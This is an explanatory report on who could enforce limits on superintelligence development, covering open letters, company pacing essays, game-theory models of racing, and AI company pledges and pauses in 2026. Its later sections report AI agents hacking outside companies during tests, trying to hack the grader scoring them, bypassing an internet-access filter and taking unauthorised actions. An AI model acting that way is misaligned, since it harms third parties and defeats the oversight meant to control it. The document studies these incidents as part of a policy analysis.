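# Who should govern superintelligence development: calls for restraint and the institutions that could act on them

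## What is being governed, and what would an enforcer need?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they mean to build it within about a decade. Scientists, politicians and, in 2026, the heads of some of those companies have called for limits on its development, but it is far from clear who could impose them.

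On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, published a short essay proposing "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They suggested measuring this by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive level. They gave no figure for any level and did not name a body that would check the safeguards or stop a company that went ahead without them. They wrote that "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. Until somebody supplies those details, such a limit depends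 on each developer being willing to follow it.

### The terms

The definition of superintelligence given above comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, launched it in October 2025. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers instead to outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, and a ban drafted in those words would take effect earlier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to outlaw "AI too powerful for humans to control". A ban in those terms would presumably allow a very capable system that people could reliably control.

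A frontier developer is a company or state project that can train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Most proposals apply only to these few organisations.

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the work of building more capable AI. Claims about whether it has begun are hard to compare because people use the phrase for two different conditions. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay on automation inside the company, Anthropic uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and writes that "we are not there yet". Some months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen", meaning that AI was playing a growing part in building the next generation of models. Both statements can be true, because AI can do more of the work without reaching full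 autonomy, in which no human takes part. Present systems fall short of full autonomy mostly in judgement. Anthropic reports that its Claude models can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but lag well behind them in choosing which goals to pursue.

Three words for restraint also have different meanings. A prohibition forbids building a kind of system, either permanently or until stated conditions hold. Casar's bill would impose a permanent prohibition. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said in Hardin's press release that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a fair account of the intention, but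 for a developer it would be no different from a ban until somebody declared the conditions met.

A pause is a temporary halt to some or all training or use of advanced models. It matters which activities stop, because a company could hold back releases for a year while training at full speed. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic announced two separate measures. It delayed the start of training for its next model and, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), paused the general release of new advanced models.

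Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, who popularised the word, wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. He had put the lower speed at 50 after Amodei's first essay, but withdrew that figure as too generous after reading the second. Whoever is right about the danger, pacing is probably harder to enforce than a halt, because an inspector can see whether a training run has stopped but needs an agreed speed limit to judge whether it is going too fast.

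### From chips to release

Building a frontier model requires chips, above all the specialised processors of the American company Nvidia. The governments of countries that make advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, can block their export. The United States and its partners already do this to China, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) describes. But export controls have no effect on an American developer that buys its chips at home.

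The chips then go into data centres, buildings that supply them with power and cooling. A data centre's owner, who may not be the developer, could turn a customer away, and the government of the territory it is in could order the owner to do so. A developer can rent chips in another country and use them over a network, which makes their location less important. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, this is why Amodei wants to limit China's remote access to data centres as well as its purchases of chips.

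The next stage is the training run. Its long first phase, pretraining, gives the model its general abilities, and later phases shape its behaviour. The developer has much discretion over when to begin. Anthropic, for example, moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said that no particular incident had prompted the change. Under the law that Amodei proposes, regulators could block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. A run produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A thief needs far fewer chips to use the model than the developer needed to train it, so controlling the supply of chips becomes much less effective once the weights exist.

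An AI company usually uses a finished model internally before releasing it to customers. Anthropic's timeline of its models lists internal access to Claude Mythos Preview before its launch. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that their output with Mythos Preview was about four times what it would have been without AI, though Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier,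 and believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

Recursive self-improvement, if it happens at all, will happen through a company's internal use of its models. At present, the company decides what a new model may do internally. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access, could observe and report on that use but would need further power to stop it. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before developers may use a much more capable model to help develop its successors. Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day version.

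Release is the last and most visible stage. A regulator can forbid the sale of a model, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone. But neither can recall a model once its developer has published it for download, as most Chinese developers do with their best models.

A rule that applied only at release would therefore not cover training or internal use, and incidents in 2026 suggest that this would be a serious gap. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases in which AI systems broke into outside organisations during security tests, with no customer involved. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Meta's Muse reached the internet through a misconfiguration while a contractor was testing it, and hacked another company. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 past evaluation runs and found that Claude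 had hacked three organisations. A developer could also build several generations of a model in-house without selling any of them. Amodei's proposal addresses this gap by requiring companies to assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as well as at launch.

### Who can build at the frontier

Few organisations can go through all these stages at the highest level. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three "frontier champions" in the United States. A more generous count gives five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and Google. In September 2026, models from the first four ranked above the best model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, which was ninth in the world on one index. The count depends on how close to the frontier a developer must be to qualify, which a statute would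 have to define. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Chinese developers are some months behind American ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, written in late 2026, the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Amodei estimated more loosely on 30 November that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought the gap might reach nine months.

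The two sides look almost level when compared by test scores. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found in October a difference of only 3% on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. But a small difference in scores is compatible with a lag of half a year, and only three of the top fifteen models on that test were Chinese. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, also finds that benchmarks of general capability always put China months behind, and attributes much of the talk of China catching up to anxiety.

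The lag in months is the more useful figure here because it roughly indicates how long a rule that bound only American developers could delay the frontier before a developer outside the rule reached it. The lag underestimates that delay if the followers depend on the leader. 80,000 Hours estimates that American companies have roughly 16 times China's computing power, and three US security agencies said in September that Chinese developers had been extracting capabilities from American models. If that extraction is an important source of Chinese progress, slowing the American frontier would slow the Chinese one too, though nobody has measured by how much.

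### Five requirements

Amodei wants safety rules to be mandatory for AI companies, as they are in aviation. An enforcer for superintelligence means a body that can order a developer to stop, find out whether it has stopped, and force it to stop if it has not. Such a body would need the same five things as a regulator that can ground aircraft.

1. Legal authority over the developer. An airline needs the regulator's permission to fly, and the law obliges it to obey the regulator's orders. A body that can only advise an AI company lacks this, however expert its staff.

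2. A defined limit. Aviation rules state what a part must withstand and how often a mechanic must inspect it, so that an airline can tell beforehand whether it complies. OpenAI and Amodei both want thresholds of capability, and neither has proposed values for them.

3. A way to detect breaches. Aviation inspectors can read maintenance records and examine the aircraft, and airlines must report faults. Google, by contrast, disclosed Gemini's break-ins of May only in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

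4. Power to stop them. Once the regulator grounds an aircraft, the airline cannot easily fly it in secret. With AI, the equivalent is being able to halt a training run, or to cut off a model that is already at work inside a company.

5. Accountability for its own conduct. An airline can challenge a grounding in court, and legislators can question the regulator about aircraft it grounded wrongly or failed to ground. An enforcer could stop developers perfectly well without this. But it would hold power over a technology on which wealth and military strength may come to depend, and whoever controlled it could use that power to favour one company or country.

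The comparison makes AI look easier to regulate than it is. An aviation authority can keep a foreign aircraft out of its airspace, but a model trained abroad may do harm in a country even if neither its developer nor the computers it runs on ever come within reach of that country's law.

### May, can and ought

"Who should govern superintelligence?" combines a legal question about who may decide under current law, a practical question about who has the means to enforce a decision, and a moral and political question about who ought to have either power.

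Legal authority, practical power and a good claim to decide do not always belong to the same institution. The United States cannot legislate for what Moonshot AI does in Beijing, but it can make the company's work harder by withholding chips. An international body might have a mandate from many governments but no access to data centres. A frontier developer can halt its own training run and is generally free to do so, but that does not mean the choice should rest with the developer. Amodei himself writes, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

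OpenAI leaves the question of limits to society. That identifies who ought to decide, but society has no inspectors and acts through legislatures, courts and agencies, each with its own jurisdiction. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence would lift the prohibition once scientists broadly agreed and the public approved, but they similarly do not say who would certify that these conditions had been met, or which public would count.

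## What do the calls for restraint ask, and whom do they address?

The first widely signed call for restraint was clearer about who should act than most of its successors. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable. If the laboratories did not agree to one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter thus addressed both the laboratories and the governments that could compel them, but it left open which governments would act and who would verify the pause. No leading laboratory stopped training such systems, either voluntarily or under government order.

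Amodei wrote in September 2026 that pausing "made little sense back then", because researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment (how well a model's aims match what people intend) to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. On this view, the signatories called for a pause too early, but they may have addressed the right parties.

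Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, thought the letter was deeply flawed and did not sign it. He later complained that opponents had used it for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted that particular pause. This suggests that asking for a specific measure can make it easier for opponents to dismiss other warnings.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, gave opponents much less to attack. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, all signed. They could sign without changing anything at their companies, because the statement requests no particular action and is addressed to no one. The center said it wanted to make it easier for experts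 to voice their concern and to "create common knowledge" of how many shared it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's second call for restraint, in October 2025, falls between these two. It begins "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", but doesn't specify who should impose the prohibition. A reader could assume Congress, the United Nations or a group of allied governments, and different signatories probably assumed different ones.

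The second half of the sentence has the same gap. It states that the prohibition is "not lifted before" two conditions hold, but doesn't identify who would lift it. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the prohibition in place after both were met without contradicting the text.

The lack of a judge matters because both conditions are open to dispute. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban, so any finding of scientific consensus would depend heavily on whose opinions counted. The scientists would also have to agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and they might accept that a safe method existed but doubt that a particular developer would use it. Public buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or an opinion poll. The institute published an American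 poll alongside the statement, but did not say how much support would be enough.

Signature counts vary by date and source. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaters urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 on 22 October 2025, the day of the launch. By that evening the Future of Life Institute was announcing over 15,000, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000. The statement's page lists more than 71,000, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, but the Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters showed 134,015 in June 2026. The difference may exist only because the institute updated one page more recently than the other.

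The range of signatories is more striking than their number. According to Hardin, they include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and an adviser on AI to the Pope. It is hard to imagine them all agreeing on which agency should have the power to shut down a data centre, and that question was presumably left out partly so that they would all sign.

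In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide, beginning with bilateral agreements between countries. He thinks that merely slowing down would do nothing about the danger. Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that has given a draft bill to congressional offices of both parties. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by popular online video creators, makes a milder demand for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The organisers plan to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, but not in Beijing.

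The institute's leaders have also moved towards naming an enforcer. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, told Scripps News, in *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*, that before building a system developers should have to show "someone who can say no" that they can control it. He describes an enforcer's job but does not specify who should do it.

### Calls from inside the industry

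"Pacing the Frontier", the letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, has one clear addressee, the US government, and asks little of it. The signatories want it to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They do not yet ask anyone to slow down. CNN's report, carried as 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described them as urging the government to slow AI development, which goes further than the letter does. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague".

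These signatories argue that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not exist. So they at least ask for those means to be created, but they leave open who would operate them and who would decide when to use them.

The open letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*), 1,224 the next day (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*) and 1,324 by 2 August, by Willison's count. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Hardly anyone from Musk's xAI seems to have signed. Mowshowitz reproduces a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Those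 are small minorities, but the count dates from launch day, and senior people signed at a much higher rate than their colleagues.

Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, OpenAI had helped shape the language, so the letter was never quite a staff revolt. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the letter far too gentle. It opens by stating that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", though this is not guaranteed. Soares replied that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the commute. Mowshowitz agreed with much of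 this but thought the letter was about as explicit as it could be without losing the signatures that made it newsworthy.

Amodei borrowed the letter's title for his essay of September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and went further. He sets out three steps, each with its own addressee:

- Frontier developers admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
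- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support.
- The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The later steps on the list depend more on people other than Amodei. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* directs his separate proposals for legislation mainly at the US federal government, and these would give officials more to do. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the essay, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. The same article reports President Trump's response that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His response mattered more than the endorsements because the second and third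 steps both need the federal government.

Pachocki published two essays that autumn. The earlier one, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), dated 6 September, is more explicit about enforcement. In it, he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’* reports that he thought independent auditors, governments or international bodies might eventually enforce the standards.

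His second essay, which OpenAI published on 22 November, leaves out the auditors and governments. In it he proposes that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he gave neither a first limit nor a starting date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that he did not say who would verify the milestone. He says he wants an industry standard to settle the first limit and what must happen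 before anyone passes it, so he seems to be leaving the missing details open to negotiation.

Altman and Greg Brockman's essay of 30 November builds on this. They address it to the other frontier developers and complain that OpenAI makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. They propose that the first threshold should depend on monitorability, whether people can still tell what a model is doing. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, which they call "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

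The vaguest of the November texts was a social media post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. He warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, and that a good outcome probably required the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'", as Common Dreams reports. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor suggested that the government should make it do so. Fithian proposed that companies stop training new frontier models immediately and that the US negotiate with China to make the halt international.

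| Text | Act requested | Addressee | Condition for lifting | Enforcer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, then governments | None beyond a minimum of six months | Governments, if laboratories do not agree |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | None | None | None |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | None | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | None |
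| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Support work on tools for pacing | US government | None, as it requests no limit yet | None |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Admit evaluators, then coordinate on pace | Frontier developers and governments | Adequate safeguards, which evaluators confirm | Governments, to require evaluators |
| Pachocki for OpenAI, 22 November 2026 | Agree not to cross common limits | Frontier developers | A milestone in monitoring | None |
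| Wang, November 2026 | Leave the "default path" | The AI industry | None | None |
| Altman and Brockman for OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | Limit superintelligence relative to people | Frontier developers, and "society" | Sufficient safeguards at each threshold | None |

Only two of the eight texts give anybody the job of compelling a developer, and neither specifies an agency.

### Is it a fault to leave the enforcer out?

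Dean Ball criticised the Statement on Superintelligence as soon as it appeared. Ball had helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was by then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He argued that people found the statement easy to sign because it didn't say how the policy would be implemented, and that any real version "would not feel nice to sign". He thought that stopping everybody from building superintelligence would require a global organisation with practically unchecked power, which might be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

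Ball made this argument in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate published by Liron Shapira. Tegmark is an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Ball said that a ban would need a law defining superintelligence, and he expected any definition to cover systems that most people would want. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, wrote better code than any human and sped up AI research. He guessed that it would exist by about 2030 and would not pose the risks that worry Tegmark. (Some of this has come early. Pachocki writes that an OpenAI model resolved a series of mathematical questions that he and his colleagues had long thought about.) Ball also argued that nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, so researchers have to build at least large parts of it and study them under constraint. Under a ban, he said,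 only an officially approved group could do this, so that group would have a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind".

Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. He said it could instead list the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require a company to convince independent experts that its system would not cause them. He compared this to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approving medicines and to the licensing of nuclear reactors. By his account, a company must show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor.

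This answers Ball's point about definitions fairly well. It also weakens the point about monopoly, because Tegmark's regulator would inspect systems, not build them, and several national regulators could each do that. But the reactor is a much better comparison than the medicine. A drug company makes and tests its product before asking to sell it, whereas testing a superintelligence may be the dangerous part, so permission would have to come first. Engineers can calculate the odds of a meltdown because they understand how reactors fail, but Tegmark himself says that most scientists in the field have no clue how to keep a vastly smarter system under control. If he is right, no company could meet his standard, and the licensing scheme would in practice be a ban.

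Ball also objected that aviation regulators check specific claims about an aircraft's parts rather than asking the manufacturer to prove it will never crash, and that it is hard to think of equivalent claims about a system that can do almost anything. He thought a regulator of such general systems would come under pressure to block models that threatened people's jobs as well as those that threatened their lives. But he had no good alternative for the worst cases. He conceded that suing the developer is no remedy if everyone is dead, and that extreme risks are a classic case for public policy beyond liability.

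Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the statement on different grounds. He argued that people can declare that they care about a goal before they agree on a method, and can work out specific plans once the declaration has created common knowledge. A view is common knowledge when many people hold it and each of them knows that the others do too. A senator who privately favours a ban may keep quiet if she thinks she is alone, and speak up once she sees Bannon and Rice on the same list. Alexander also questioned why the implementation had to take the form Ball feared. Mowshowitz defended the statement too, and denied that the only choices were a global authority with unchecked power and building superintelligence as soon as it became possible.

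The omission is no fault by that standard, since the Future of Life Institute says on the same page that it wants to "create common knowledge" of opposition to a rush. There is some evidence that the statement worked. Legislators in both Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026, and Miotti cites the statement as a sign of political momentum for a ban. But OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that July, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, so it is hard to tell how much the signatures contributed.

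Tegmark's defence was that campaigners rightly demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that this was relevant. He seems right about the order of events, since legislatures can settle the age limits after campaigners demand a ban. Ball's answer is a stronger objection to the idea that the details will then be easy to work out. An inspector can see a child at a loom, and a child labour law does a great deal of good even if some factories ignore it, whereas a prohibition on superintelligence might fail completely if a single developer ignored it.

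Ball surprised his opponents by saying that he would have kept silent if the statement had simply read that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to a ban that would last until someone proves the technology safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had assumed that the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would really have stayed silent, but Ball's logic holds up either way. The conditions make the statement sound moderate, yet they require more oversight than a permanent ban would. Both kinds of ban need someone to detect breaches and stop them, but a conditional ban also needs someone to license the research that might satisfy the conditions and someone to rule on whether it has.

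Ball has since joined OpenAI, where he is head of strategic futures, and in July 2026 he signed the employees' letter. He wrote that he did not know whether slowing AI down would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for how to do it "would be negligent". Signing the letter does not mean he supports prohibition, and OpenAI had endorsed it. But the two sides are closer than they were, since both now want someone to design a way to slow AI down.

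The common-knowledge defence suits people whose only power over AI development is their signature. It is much weaker for the November texts by Altman and Wang, because Altman can set a limit for OpenAI without waiting for society to answer, and Wang runs the laboratory whose path he wants the industry to leave.

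## Can the companies restrain themselves?

Altman and Amodei both say they want the industry to go more slowly, but their companies have kept building more capable models. A developer can sincerely want everyone to wait and still do better by racing, so this is not necessarily hypocrisy.

### Two games

In a hypothetical game, developers A and B each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race ahead or wait for safety work to catch up. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything a developer cares about, including its own safety. A's payoff comes first.

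| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by racing. So A gains 1 by racing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so they both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking beforehand doesn't help, since each would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

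The payoff of 4 in that table is right only if racing alone wins a great prize. A developer might doubt this, for instance because it fears losing control of the system it would be racing to build. Suppose the lone racer gets only 2.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should now wait if B will wait (3 against 2) and race if B will race (1 against 0). Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B waits. On average, waiting is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Waiting is better when 3p exceeds 1 + p, which means p is above one half. In this game the developers only need to trust each other, so an outsider who could confirm that a rival had really stopped might get both to wait. In the first game, that confirmation would not change either developer's choice.

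Restraint requires more trust when there are more developers. Suppose there are five, the more generous count of those at the frontier, and that if even one races, everyone who waits is worse off. If A thinks each of its four rivals has the same chance of waiting, independently of the others, that chance must be above about 84% for it to be more likely than not that all four wait.

A fine can make waiting the better choice in the first game. Suppose a regulator catches a racing developer with probability q and fines it F, in the same units as the payoffs. Racing was better by 1 in both columns, so waiting becomes better once the expected fine, qF, exceeds 1. A regulator that catches half of all racers needs a fine above 2, and one that catches a tenth needs a fine above 10, which may be more than the company can pay. In the second game, a smaller fine also helps by lowering the trust required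 to (1 − qF)/2. An expected fine of 0.5 lowers it from one half to one quarter.

Nobody knows which game the companies are playing, and the companies themselves may disagree. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet. A developer who expected that of its own next model should put a low value on racing alone. But Amodei also thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and anyone who fears that will see waiting alone as a disaster. Real developers also choose repeatedly, so in principle they could punish a rival who races by racing next time. This only works if they can see what the rival is doing, and most of the training happens out of sight.

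### Pledges and pauses

A company that holds back alone can lose money without preventing a race, as Anthropic found early on. In the summer of 2022 it had a chatbot, the first Claude, that was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, he held it back for more testing, partly to avoid triggering a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei later said he suspected the decision was right, but "not totally clear-cut".

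Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. It committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's main reason was a collective action problem, which is essentially the reasoning of the first game. If Anthropic slowed down to add safeguards and others didn't, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead.

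Under an appendix on commitments related to competitors in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic would still delay if it were ahead, but only until it had used up its lead. The commitment therefore covers only delays that would not put the company behind its competitors.

The text of Anthropic's old pledge included an exception, but many readers reasonably took the pledge to be firmer than it was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post also acknowledges that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one reader objected that it would be odd to read "we will delay" as meaning "unless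 other groups are not also delaying".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. In thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he expects a company to modify its risk threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has promised a report on where the company stands, so Anthropic will itself judge whether it has crossed a threshold that it set and can change.

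The pauses of 2026 have a better claim to be real restraint, because training stopped. OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring them. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a later phase of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on models being prepared for release. OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

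The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Because the two news agencies disagreed on why OpenAI had paused, they were poorly placed to judge whether it had fixed the problem.

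Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks over the summer after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its old job. The exit criteria are a good idea because they tie the end of a pause to a result instead of a date, but Anthropic wrote them and decided when its teams had met them. Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

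All of these pauses came after something had gone wrong, but no incident prompted Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run. Amodei says the delay is meant to allow better protection of the model's weights and better alignment, and that he will extend it beyond January if progress is unsatisfactory. The hold on general releases is to last until the company gets better at spotting misuse. Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

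The most detailed attack on the delay is a post on the programmer's blog Tech Trenches. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The company had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among the investor risks in its share prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The post contrasts the six-week delay with a larger sacrifice earlier, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That episode is probably the best evidence that Anthropic will give up something valuable, but the company held back only the release and could still use the model internally.

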